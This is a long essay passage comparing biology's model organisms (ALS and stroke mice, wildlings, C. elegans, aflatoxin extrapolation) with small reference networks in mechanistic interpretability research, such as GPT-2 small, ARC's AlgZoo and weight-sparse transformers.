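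The human evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The main trial showed no significant benefit for patients' movement after six months. A significant difference appeared only after a year, when the patients who had started on placebo were also taking the drug. The US approved tofersen in 2023 because it lowered a marker of nerve damage in the blood, by 40–50% according to *Tofersen (Qalsody®)*, a page from NINDS, the American government's neurology institute. Most people with ALS have no *SOD1* mutation, and their disease seems to develop differently. Ludolph and Wiesenfarth say that after 25 years, researchers still disagree about how much they can learn about it from the mouse.

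Stroke research has a similar history. *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke* (O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues, 2006) lists the drugs that researchers had tested for protecting the brain. The 114 that had been given to patients had not been clearly better in animals than the other 912, so it is doubtful that developers were choosing the best candidates. Experimenters also tended to use young, healthy animals and to treat them soon after the stroke or before it, whereas patients are usually older, often have high blood pressure and may reach hospital hours later.

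One of the most promising stroke drugs, NXY-059, failed in 2007 in a trial with more than 3,000 patients. Malcolm Macleod and colleagues reviewed the animal studies and found much smaller benefits in the experiments that had assigned animals to groups at random. But the clot-dissolving drug tPA helped rabbits in 1985 and patients ten years later, so the record doesn't show that animals are useless for stroke research. It is hard to say how good they are because so many of the experiments were poor.

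### Mice that have never been ill

Researchers usually reduce noise in animal experiments by making the animals and their surroundings more uniform. Most laboratories keep their mice free of known pathogens, which also leaves the animals' immune systems inexperienced. In 2016 David Masopust's group at the University of Minnesota reported that adult laboratory mice have immune systems like a newborn baby's, with few of the memory T cells that adult humans and pet-shop mice build up through infections. When the group housed laboratory mice with pet-shop mice, some of the laboratory mice died of infections they caught, but the survivors' immune cells became much more like those of adult humans.

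In 2019, Stephan Rosshart and colleagues, mostly at NIH, tested whether this matters for drugs. They implanted embryos of a standard laboratory strain into wild mice, so the pups had laboratory genes and a wild mouse's microbes. They called these animals wildlings and gave them two treatments that had misled researchers.

The mouse version of TGN1412, an antibody that put six healthy volunteers in London into intensive care in 2006, mainly boosts cells that calm the immune system in ordinary laboratory mice, but it caused inflammation in wildlings. A treatment that blocks TNF, an inflammatory protein, had protected laboratory mice from a lethal dose of endotoxin but had not saved patients with sepsis, and it didn't save the wildlings either.

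These results are impressive, but the researchers tested only two treatments and already knew that both had failed in humans. The results don't show whether tests in wildlings would also rule out drugs that work.

Standardization is still defensible. Ankeny and Leonelli count highly standardized animals in standardized surroundings among the key parts of the original repertoire, because they let laboratories compare and repeat results. Researchers can bring variation back once they understand the basic system. Exposing mice to microbes also makes experiments harder, since each pet shop supplies a different mixture of infections and experimenters need larger groups to detect effects despite the extra variation. A sensible compromise might be to work out a mechanism in clean mice and then repeat the most important experiments in dirty ones.

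Standardization is harder to undo in studies of behaviour. In 2026 the philosopher Nemati argued that "naturalistic" experiments need new equipment and standards of their own, which again determine what the animals can do.

### Species chosen for speed

The developmental biologist Jessica Bolker pointed out in 1995 that the standard species are a biased sample as well as a small one. Laboratories want animals that develop quickly, mature early, stay small and breed all year round in constant conditions. Species with these traits tend to develop in a rigid way that the environment does little to change, so biologists who study only them will probably underestimate how much the environment matters. In many turtles, for example, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female. Some water fleas grow helmets when they detect chemicals from a predator. A laboratory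 that keeps conditions constant would miss such effects even in a flexible species.

The fruit fly became the textbook example of how an embryo establishes its head and tail ends, but many insects develop differently. A fruit fly embryo lays out nearly all its body segments at once, within about three hours, and a protein called Bicoid that spreads from the head end helps set the pattern. Only some flies have the *bicoid* gene. Mosquitoes and flour beetles lack it, and the beetle adds most of its segments one after another, as many insects do.

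Bolker did not measure the size of the bias. A rigid animal can also be the best one to start with, as the worm was for finding the genes behind cell death. The bias does more harm when one species has to represent a whole group. Bolker later distinguished exemplars, which represent a broad class of species, from surrogates, which replace one particular target. Being unusual is a serious fault in an exemplar, but an unusual species can be a good surrogate if it responds to the experiment as the target would.

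### The worm's wiring diagram

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published a map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*. They had cut worms into thousands of thin slices, photographed them under an electron microscope and traced 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical connections by hand. No other animal had a comparable map for decades. Yet nearly forty years later biologists still could not use the map to predict reliably what the worm's neurons would do.

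The map shows where neurons connect, but mostly not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Neurons can also signal to cells they have no connection with, by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides. In 2023 Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton measured the signals directly. They used light to activate one neuron at a time while recording the others, and covered more than 23,000 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The results differed considerably from the predictions of models based on the wiring. Some signals passed between neurons with no direct connection, and many of these disappeared in mutants that couldn't release neuropeptides normally. The measurements also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the anatomy did.

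The map was still very useful. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie and colleagues used it to decide which neurons to destroy with a laser, and worked out how the worm backs away from a touch. In 2024 a group of fly researchers went further and simulated the fly's brain from its wiring diagram. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding, but it also used estimates of which neurons excite and which inhibit. A wiring diagram seems most useful for choosing which experiments to do.

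Artificial networks have no neuropeptides, and anyone with the weights and the input can calculate exactly what a network will do. The worm's wiring diagram is more like the simplified circuit diagrams that interpretability researchers draw, which can also leave out paths that affect the output.

### How far have regulators moved?

American law required animal tests before a new drug could go into human trials until Congress removed the requirement in December 2022. Companies may now submit evidence from cell cultures, computer models or organ chips (small devices that hold living human cells). In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration said it wanted animal safety studies to become the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. That December it proposed letting developers of many antibodies shorten or skip long studies in monkeys. In November 2025 Britain published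 a plan to end some skin and eye tests on animals by the end of 2026 and to use fewer dogs and monkeys in certain drug studies by 2030.

None of these measures bans animal tests for medicines, and most new drugs still go through them. The replacements are also models and can fail for the same reasons. In 2022, researchers at Emulate, which sells liver chips, tested them on 27 drugs whose effects on patients were already known. The chips identified 87% of the toxic drugs and flagged no safe drugs as toxic. That is a good result, but as with the wildlings, the more important test is a drug whose effect on people is not yet known. A better model also would not have fixed the ALS studies that compared five mice with five others, because those groups were too small.

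Each of these failures suggests something to check before relying on a reference network:

| What went wrong | Case in biology | What to ask about a network |
|---|---|---|
| Success on some targets passed for evidence about others | Unbroken genes in *E. coli* | Has anyone checked this particular finding in other networks? |
| The verdict depended on what researchers compared | Inflammation in mice and humans | How did they choose the features, and would another choice reverse the result? |
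| Researchers mistook noise for an effect | ALS and stroke drugs | How much do networks differ when only the seed changes? |
| The model had an exaggerated cause | 23 copies of *SOD1* | Is the trait much stronger than it would be in a frontier system? |
| Standard conditions removed something important | Pathogen-free mice | What training or inputs do frontier systems get that this network doesn't? |
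| Convenient traits came with unusual ones | Fast-developing species | Is the network easy to study because it is unusual? |
| A detailed description did not predict behaviour | The worm's wiring diagram | Does the explanation predict what happens when someone changes the network? |

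## What justifies carrying a result from one species to another?

Biologists often have to decide whether a result will hold in another species before anyone can check it there. In the 1970s the Japanese biochemist Akira Endo was testing compactin, a substance from a mould that blocks an enzyme the body needs to make cholesterol. It did not lower blood cholesterol in rats, but it lowered it by about half in laying hens, and later tests found that it also worked in dogs and monkeys. Compactin was the first statin, a family of drugs that many millions of people now take to lower their cholesterol. The result in hens predicted the effect in humans better than the result in rats did, although humans are much more closely related to rats.

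Philosophers of biology disagree about what justifies trusting one animal over another, and some of their accounts would have given Endo poor advice.

### Organisms as representations

Ankeny and Leonelli hold that a model organism represents other organisms, as a scale model represents a bridge. They argue that it does so more widely than other laboratory species, because researchers use it to study many phenomena (a broad target) and expect the results to hold in many species (a broad scope). The repertoire supports these expectations because it includes what biologists already know about evolution and the organism. It also includes stock centres and long-term funding, but neither is a reason to think that a rat's liver handles a drug as a human liver does.

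In *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations* (2023), Sartori accepts much of this account but argues that the repertoire can't justify an inference until researchers say exactly what they are inferring. For this, Sartori uses DEKI (denote, exemplify, key and impute), a general scheme for scientific representation by the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen.

Suppose that 50 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight shrinks tumours in mice. The mice denote human patients if researchers use them to stand for patients. They exemplify the effective dose if they have this property and the experiment makes it noticeable. By contrast, Sartori remarks that the fruit flies in a kitchen exemplify nothing. A key is a rule that converts the property of the mice into a property of patients. Finally, researchers impute the converted property to patients, which means they claim, perhaps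 wrongly, that patients have it.

The human dose depends heavily on the rule used to convert it from the mouse dose. If researchers scale a mouse dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram by body weight, a 60-kilogram patient gets 3,000 milligrams. Small animals clear most drugs faster for their weight, so drug developers often scale by body surface area instead, dividing the mouse dose per kilogram by about 12. The patient then gets about 250 milligrams.

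Other keys match parts by what they do. Flies and humans both have proteins that fold the chromosomes into a particular three-dimensional shape, but the important proteins differ. CTCF is the main one in vertebrates, but the fly's version sits at only 28% of the boundaries between folded regions, and other proteins probably matter more in flies. It would therefore be wrong to carry the list of fly proteins straight over to humans. A functional identity key, as Sartori calls it, matches the set of fly proteins to whichever human proteins do the same job.

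Sartori calls such rules local keys. Ankeny and Leonelli had equated the key with the whole repertoire, which Sartori calls a broad key. A local key is like the legend of a treasure map. It lets the reader see which spot on the island the X marks, but the treasure may not be there. To find out, the reader has to dig or have other reasons to trust the map, and the broad key can supply such reasons. Researchers often leave the local key unstated. Sartori's example is a 2021 study of how anaesthetics impair the behaviour of *C. elegans*, which presents its results as relevant to humans but gives little detail on how a worm's behaviour translates into a person's.

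### Organisms as specimens

In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, Levy and Currie think it is misleading to compare model organisms with theoretical models. Their example of a theoretical model is a pair of equations that Vito Volterra published in 1926 to explain why predatory fish had become relatively more common in the Adriatic when the First World War stopped most fishing. Volterra chose every assumption in the equations, so he could compare each one with real fish. Levy and Currie regard the fruit fly, which nobody designed to resemble anything, as a specimen from a larger class, so biologists need evidence that it is typical of that class.

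Some of that evidence is circumstantial. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how a nerve cell produces an electrical signal, working mainly on the giant nerve fibre of a squid. They had not repeated the full analysis in other species. But earlier experiments had shown that changing sodium and potassium concentrations had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and mammalian hearts, so they suggested that the basic mechanism might be the same.

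Common ancestry is the other main source of evidence. Nobody has measured the metabolism of a live colossal squid, which weighs around half a ton and lives in the deep sea. In 2010 the biologists Rosa and Seibel estimated it from smaller squid of the same family. If these relatives share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and the colossal squid has probably kept it. From their estimate, Rosa and Seibel concluded that the animal needs far less food than other top predators in the region and therefore waits for prey instead of chasing it.

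Ancestry is most useful for basic traits that much of the body depends on, because evolution seldom changes them. It is less useful for bacteria, which can acquire genes from unrelated species. In Endo's case, ancestry would also have favoured the rat over the hen. It would have been more useful to know that rats carry little of their cholesterol in LDL, the particles that statins mainly lower in people, and that their livers respond to compactin by making much more of the enzyme it blocks.

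The squid example also makes the specimen account look less distinct from Sartori's. Rosa and Seibel needed a general model relating metabolism to size to get from a small squid's metabolic rate to an enormous one's, and Sartori calls this kind of rule a local key. An argument from one species to another needs both Levy and Currie's explanation of why biologists may expect a resemblance and the account Sartori asks biologists to give of what that resemblance consists of.

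### Organisms as places to intervene

The philosopher Marcel Weber thinks model organisms are valuable mainly because researchers can experiment on them. Researchers can change one thing, keep the rest as constant as possible and see what follows. Inbreeding and genetic engineering make this easier. Weber doubts that a fly is a model in the way Volterra's equations are, because no single rule matches each part of the fly to a part of some other animal. Researchers also use model organisms to develop techniques, such as one introduced in flies in 1993 that lets them switch on a chosen gene in chosen cells. Biologists have since adapted it for zebrafish, frogs and mice.

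An intervention can show that a gene causes an effect in flies, which neither ancestry nor a key could establish, but it can't show by itself that the gene does the same in mice. Biologists can sometimes test a gene from one species in another, as when they put a human gene into worms and it prevented cell deaths. Running nearly the same experiment in both species also helps, because any difference in the results is then more likely to come from the animals than from the methods.

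### Organisms as carriers of models

In *Representing with model organisms*, Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda try to reconcile these positions. They agree with Levy and Currie that an organism is not itself a model, and with Sartori that biologists use organisms to build models that represent other species. In their view, the organism is the carrier, the physical thing whose features researchers select a few of and interpret as a mechanism.

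Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda give the example of the ABC model of flowers, which biologists worked out in *Arabidopsis* and snapdragons. Three kinds of gene activity, A, B and C, overlap in the rings of a developing flower. A alone produces sepals, A and B together produce petals, B and C produce stamens, and C alone produces carpels, where the seeds develop. The model includes these genes and where they are active but leaves out nearly everything else about the plant. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda compare the organism to a territory and the model to a map of one part of it, which biologists then use to navigate other territories.

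Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, in *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms*, conclude that scope is a property of each model, not of the organism. Researchers might use mice to build one model that holds for all animals, another for mammals and a third only for mice and their close relatives. The question of whether mice in general are good models of humans is therefore badly posed, as the dispute over inflammation in mice also suggested.

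Biologists may even have to decide separately whether each part of a model carries over to other species. The B and C parts of the flower scheme hold in a wide range of flowering plants, though the rings where the genes are active can shift. In tulips, B genes are also active in the outermost ring, which looks like petals instead of green sepals. The A part has been much harder to find outside *Arabidopsis* and its relatives.

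The carrier account is less helpful to someone who has not yet chosen a species. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda point out that keys apply only once a model exists. To choose an organism, they rely instead on ancestry and evolutionary conservation, as Levy and Currie do.

### Exemplars and surrogates

The evidence needed also depends on whether the animal is, in Bolker's terms, an exemplar of a whole group or a surrogate for one target. Biologists often treat the zebrafish as an exemplar for vertebrate embryos. A claim about a whole group needs support from several of its members, preferably distantly related ones and not just those that are easy to keep.

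An unusual trait can even make a surrogate more useful. Laying hens make large amounts of cholesterol for their eggs, which helped Endo test whether compactin could reduce cholesterol.

Researchers can easily slip from using a species as a surrogate to using it as an exemplar. A researcher might choose mice as a surrogate for patients with one disease, get a good result and then write that "mammals" respond in this way. That claim treats the mice as an exemplar of mammals, even though nobody has studied a second mammal.

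### Three kinds of validity

Researchers commonly judge animal models of disease by three kinds of validity, which the psychologist Paul Willner set out for models of depression in 1984. A model has face validity if the animals' symptoms look like those of the disease. It has construct validity if the symptoms arise in the same way, and predictive validity if treatments have the same effects in the animals as in patients.

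An animal model can have one kind of validity without the others. In the forced swim test, a researcher puts a mouse or rat into a cylinder of water that it can't climb out of and measures how long it floats without struggling. Many antidepressants make the animals struggle for longer, so the test has some predictive validity. Its face validity is doubtful, because floating may be a way to save energy rather than a sign of despair. The drugs also change the animals' behaviour within a day or so, whereas patients usually need weeks to improve, which suggests the test measures some effect other than the one that helps patients. A drug that helps patients through a new mechanism might fail the test.

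When the causes of a condition are mostly unknown, researchers often study only part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how schizophrenia and autism researchers isolate intermediate traits they can measure in several species, such as poor working memory. A drug that improves working memory in mice may then improve it in people, though it might leave the rest of the condition unchanged.

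Predictive validity doesn't require resemblance. In the mid-twentieth century, laboratories injected women's urine into clawed frogs, which laid eggs within about a day if the woman was pregnant. The frogs responded to a human hormone, but nobody treated them as a model of human pregnancy. Their excellent record justified using them for further pregnancy tests and very little else. Researchers need some construct validity to extend a model to treatments not yet tried in patients. The standard ALS mouse clearly has it only for the few patients with *SOD1* mutations.

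### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers have to know how a disease works in people to establish construct validity, but they are studying animals because they don't know that. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott asks what justifies the extrapolation if nobody has confirmed the result in the target, and what use the model is if somebody has.

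One response is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, which Steel calls simple induction. Oddly, this makes extrapolation easier when researchers know less about two species, because they know of fewer differences between them. It also fails fairly often. *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species* (Gold, Manley and Ames, 1992) reports that, in tests on rats, mice and hamsters, a chemical that causes cancer in one species also does so in a second about 75% of the time. That rate is modest, given that the animals are closely related and roughly half of the chemicals in such tests come out positive anyway.

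Researchers could also treat every animal result as a hypothesis and test it in the target species. This is sensible when possible, but they can't test a suspected carcinogen by feeding it to people.

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, stage by stage, from cause to effect. They then compare the animal with the target species at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that would change the result. They can often skip the early stages, because differences there would show up later. Suppose A leads to B, B to C and C to D, and any important difference at B or C would also change D. If D is the same in both species, researchers can conclude that B and C are similar enough without observing them.

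### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and humans

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on crops such as maize and peanuts. Experiments had shown that it causes liver cancer in rats but had not found this effect in mice. People who ate more of it had more liver cancer, but something else might have been responsible. Toxicologists therefore needed to know whether people respond to aflatoxin more like rats or mice.

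Enzymes in the liver first convert aflatoxin into a highly reactive form, a step toxicologists call phase I metabolism. In phase II, other enzymes neutralize the reactive form. Whatever escapes them can attach to DNA, forming an adduct. According to AOP-Wiki, a public database of the steps by which chemicals cause harm, the cell may then fail to repair the damage, or may repair it wrongly, and the errors can eventually lead to liver cancer.

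Metabolism was a good place to compare the species because animals often process the same chemical differently. The important difference was in phase II, where mice neutralized the reactive form extremely well and rats and humans did not. Phase I was similar in all three species but faster in mice, so someone who looked only at phase I might have expected mice to be in the most danger.

The later stages supported the same conclusion. In the livers of living rats, the reactive form attached to DNA at guanine, one of the four DNA letters, and the affected cells had unusually many mutations at those sites. Researchers found the same kind of mutation in human cells in a dish, and in active cancer genes in exposed rats but not in unexposed rats. Steel concludes that the rat was the better model.

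In a later experiment, reported in 2010, Stewart Sell and colleagues intervened at the decisive stage, as they should on Weber's account. They studied mice that lacked the enzyme mainly responsible for neutralizing aflatoxin. After a dose of aflatoxin, these mice had about a hundred times as many adducts in their livers as normal mice.

*Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) explains a theorem of Steel's that lets toxicologists draw a precise but modest conclusion about people from results in rats. If a chemical raises the risk of cancer in rats through a mechanism with no branches that work against each other, it also raises the average risk in humans, provided that the mechanism is intact in at least some of them. For example, if aflatoxin causes 10 extra cancers per 1,000 people with an intact mechanism, and something blocks the mechanism in 80% of the population, the average is 2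 extra cancers per 1,000. The condition about branches is necessary because a chemical might both damage DNA and slow the growth of tumours. If humans were immune only to the DNA damage, a chemical that gave rats cancer could protect people from it.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which may depend on factors absent from the rat experiments. In a large study of men in Shanghai, those exposed to aflatoxin had about 3 times the usual risk of liver cancer, and those infected with the hepatitis B virus had about 7 times. Men with both had about 60 times the usual risk. Experiments on ordinary rats could not have revealed this combined effect, because rats don't catch hepatitis B.

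### Does process tracing need too much knowledge?

Steel's method may seem to require the knowledge it was meant to replace. Researchers can't tell which stages are likely to differ unless they already understand a good deal about the target. If they compared every stage to be safe, they would in effect be studying the disease in humans.

Partial knowledge of how a process works in humans is often enough to justify carrying over a result from another species, and it is much easier to get than full knowledge. Toxicologists could study human enzymes and cells without giving anyone aflatoxin. In Shanghai, researchers measured adducts in the urine of men who had already eaten it, so they could observe a late stage of the process in living people.

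Sometimes one fact about the target species is enough to decide whether a result carries over. Limonene, a chemical in orange peel, causes kidney tumours in male rats because it binds to a protein that then builds up in their kidneys. Humans don't make this protein. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided that tumours that arise this way are not evidence of danger to people, without needing to know how human kidney cancers begin.

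This reply works less well when researchers don't understand the mechanism even in the animal, as with most psychiatric conditions. They may also overlook the stage that matters. For example, two species could form the same number of adducts but repair them at very different rates. Russo adds that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of effects. Showing that a chemical causes cancer in both rats and people would not show that it does so in the same way.

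Process tracing is not always necessary, either. Russo notes that doctors apply the results of drug trials to new patients without comparing mechanisms in the two groups. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* calls Steel's account the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but allows that some extrapolations may not need process tracing.

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares it with three other strategies: generalizing from observed cases, reasoning from ancestry, and looking for agreement among different models. It concludes that a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar. Agreement can still be good evidence when the models are unlike each other. Compactin worked in hens, dogs and monkeys, which share little that humans don't. Results from three strains of rat would probably have agreed too, but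 would have been wrong about humans.

### What any inference has to supply

These accounts conflict less in practice than in theory, because each is strongest on a different part of the inference. Together they demand the following from anyone who carries a result from a model to a target:

- An exact claim, which names the phenomenon, the species it covers and the rule for converting the result. It should also be clear whether the claim concerns the size of an effect or only its direction.
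- Evidence that the cause really has this effect in the model, ideally from an experiment that changes the cause and uses enough animals to rule out chance.
- A reason to expect the target to be similar, such as shared ancestry, related measurements in other species or agreement among very different models.
- A comparison with the target at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter, using whatever partial observations are possible.
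- An account of which differences would defeat the claim, so that other researchers know what to look for.

How strong the evidence must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Tumours in rats can justify keeping a mould toxin out of food, but prescribing a drug requires more evidence than a cure in rats.

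## What makes a network tractable, and what does that cost?

Researchers have to establish a result in one network before they can apply it to another, and this is far easier in some networks than in others. A tractable network runs on hardware the researchers can get, and its activations fit on disks they can afford. They can also alter its parts, retrain it with one thing changed, and divide it into pieces that each do a recognizable job. Most of these properties depend on the network's size, so researchers can work them out in advance. Whether a network divides neatly is harder to predict, and some networks with only a few hundred parameters don't.

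### The arithmetic of size

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. At the usual 2 bytes each, they take up about 0.25 GB, which fits on a phone. A network with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB and just fits on one H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. A trillion parameters take up 2 TB, which would fill 25 H100s and leave no room for computation.

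Researchers often run a large amount of text through a network and save the activations, for example to train a sparse autoencoder. If they save one list of numbers per token after each layer, the storage they need is:

tokens × width × layers × 2 bytes

The width is the length of each list. GPT-2 small has a width of 768 and 12 layers, so 100 million tokens produce about 1.8 TB, which fits on an ordinary external drive. (Saving the neurons' activations too would make the total five times as large.) Olmo 3 32B, a fully open network from the Allen Institute for AI, has a width of 5,120 and 64 layers (*Olmo 3*, 2025), so the same text produces about 65.5 TB.

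| | GPT-2 small | Olmo 3 32B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.25 GB | 64 GB | about 260 |
| Activations for 100 million tokens | 1.8 TB | 65.5 TB | about 36 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 2,560 | about 18 |
| Pairs of attention heads | 10,296 | 3.3 million | about 320 |

A network's activations grow more slowly in number than its weights because doubling the network's width doubles the activations in each layer but roughly quadruples the weights between layers.

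As a network gets larger, the computation needed grows fastest for experiments that alter it. A network does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a single ablation takes about 260 times as much computation in Olmo 3 32B as in GPT-2 small. The larger network also has more parts to ablate. Researchers sometimes have to remove heads two at a time, because one head can compensate for the loss of another. Testing every pair on the same prompts would take about 80,000 times as much computation in the larger network.

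The compute needed for retraining varies even more. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports that training a network with 100 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens took 1.7 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), while training one with a billion parameters on ten times as much text took 233. Those runs were short. According to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a Stanford team trained five copies of GPT-2 small, each with its own seed, on 209 billion tokens. Scaling up the first *LinMix* figure in proportion to network size and amount of text suggests that one such copy would now take around 140 GPU-hours, or less than $300 at $2 an hour.

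*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about 1.05 million GPU-hours. Including the later stages, training cost about $2.75 million when priced by the GPU-hour. A student could retrain GPT-2 small with one thing changed and repeat the experiment with several seeds, but few university groups could do this even once with Olmo.

### What the easy subjects yielded

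Some of the field's most complete explanations come from very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, as a clock returns to 1 after 12. The network treats each number as an angle, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary.

For a few frequencies *k*, the network represents the inputs *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of 2π*ka*/113 and 2π*kb*/113. It then combines them to get the angle for *a* + *b*, using the rule from school trigonometry, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and the matching rule for sines. It scores each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over the frequencies. For the right answer, every angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. With only one frequency, the best wrong answers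 would score 0.998, but a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

Sharkey et al. use this network as an example of how differently people and networks can solve the same problem. The explanation also cleared up why the network memorized its training examples early on but suddenly began to get unseen sums right much later. Once Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure, they saw that the trigonometric method had been forming gradually before the improvement.

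The next test was an ordinary language model, GPT-2 small. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues had studied how it completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the market, Tom gave a coin to". The network predicts "Anna", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit of 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "Tom" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer a third group away from "Tom", and the third group copies "Anna" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers kept the circuit and held everything outside it at its average activity, the network retained 87% of its preference for the right name.

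Researchers have since had to qualify this result, starting with the original team. When they disabled the main name-copying heads, other heads that had contributed little took over the copying. An experimenter who removes heads one at a time can therefore underestimate how much each one normally contributes.

The circuit researchers find also depends partly on how they look for it. They identify important heads by comparing the network's activity on the original sentence with its activity on an altered one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, note that different heads can seem necessary depending on whether the alteration swaps the names or changes the sentence template. They also describe work in which several quite different circuits account for one task equally well. Sharkey et al. note that attention heads often have several functions,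 so a head that copies names here may do something else in a recipe. The broad account (notice the repeated name, suppress it, copy the other) is better supported than the list of 26 heads.

### Small does not mean understood

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that the largest one its researchers more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had also tried to understand one with 432 parameters, but failed despite substantial effort.

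That network reads ten numbers one at a time and picks the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC wants an explanation good enough to predict this accuracy from the weights, without running the network on examples. The prediction should also be at least as accurate as an estimate made by testing the network on random examples with the same amount of computation.

A 10-parameter network that does the task for just two numbers shows what success looks like. It multiplies each input by a positive coefficient that depends on the inputs, then compares the results. In most cases the coefficients can only push the answer in the right direction. In the rest they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network fails only when the inputs are almost the same. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would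 have needed tens of thousands of examples to estimate the rate as accurately.

ARC also measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. If a weight could have been positive or negative and the explanation needs it to be positive, checking it adds one bit. The checks for the 10-parameter network add up to about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied. The 10-parameter network plausibly meets this standard.

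ARC's researchers could make sense of some parts of the 432-parameter network. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, and others track what the largest would be with one number left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that gets 99% right. But they had accounted for only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons. The rest have denser connections, and most don't correspond to anything in the handmade version. In the comments on *AlgZoo*, a reader described much of the remaining behaviour as a spiral through the space of activations, but this didn't predict the network's accuracy either.

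This is a much stricter standard than the one Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small, and many practical uses of interpretability don't need it. Someone who wants to know whether a network has detected a repeated name doesn't have to predict its error rate. But the example shows that researchers can identify several parts correctly and still lack an explanation of the whole.

Size may not be the main difficulty. ARC's later paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that beat random sampling on networks with more than 300,000 weights, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. Those networks were untrained and had random weights, so their activations followed simple statistical patterns. Training creates structure that breaks these patterns, and ARC has not yet extended the method to trained networks.

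### Networks built to be legible

Researchers can also try to train a network that is easier to read. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They trained GPT-2-style networks on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest networks, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

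To measure legibility, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense network that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the network has to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and a second distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the quoted text. The circuit has nine connections.

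Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets. The network did make this error, as did dense networks of similar ability.

Sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of equal ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the network larger can improve both. If the computation ratio held at larger sizes, a sparse equivalent of Olmo 3 32B would cost between $210 million and $2.1 billion to pretrain. Gao and colleagues don't expect such networks ever to reach the frontier, though they hope to build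 a series up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described it as difficult to keep these networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Even in a sparse network, most of the nonzero weights have no simple description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed weights one at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when each one mattered, and tested the rules on new text. The rules worked reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse networks, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

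The small circuits can also mislead. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) confirmed that sparse networks usually have smaller circuits, then gave the search method the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason for the network to have learned the task.

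Drori also tried a simplified version of the indirect-object task, in which the network has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search for circuits used only sentences that paired a man with a woman. Many of the circuits it found failed completely when both people were of the same sex, though the full network still got 81% of those sentences right. Drori replaced removed parts with zeros instead of averages, which may have made the failures worse. The results are evidence against the search method, but they don't settle whether sparse training itself is useful.

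### Does a legible network still represent ordinary ones?

Sparse training could make a network easier to map but less like a dense network, much as Calvin Bridges made the laboratory fly easier to map by making it less like a wild fly. The bracket experiment is encouraging because a weakness that Gao and colleagues predicted from a sparse circuit also appeared in dense networks. This evidence is indirect, though, since a dense network might be bad at long lists for another reason.

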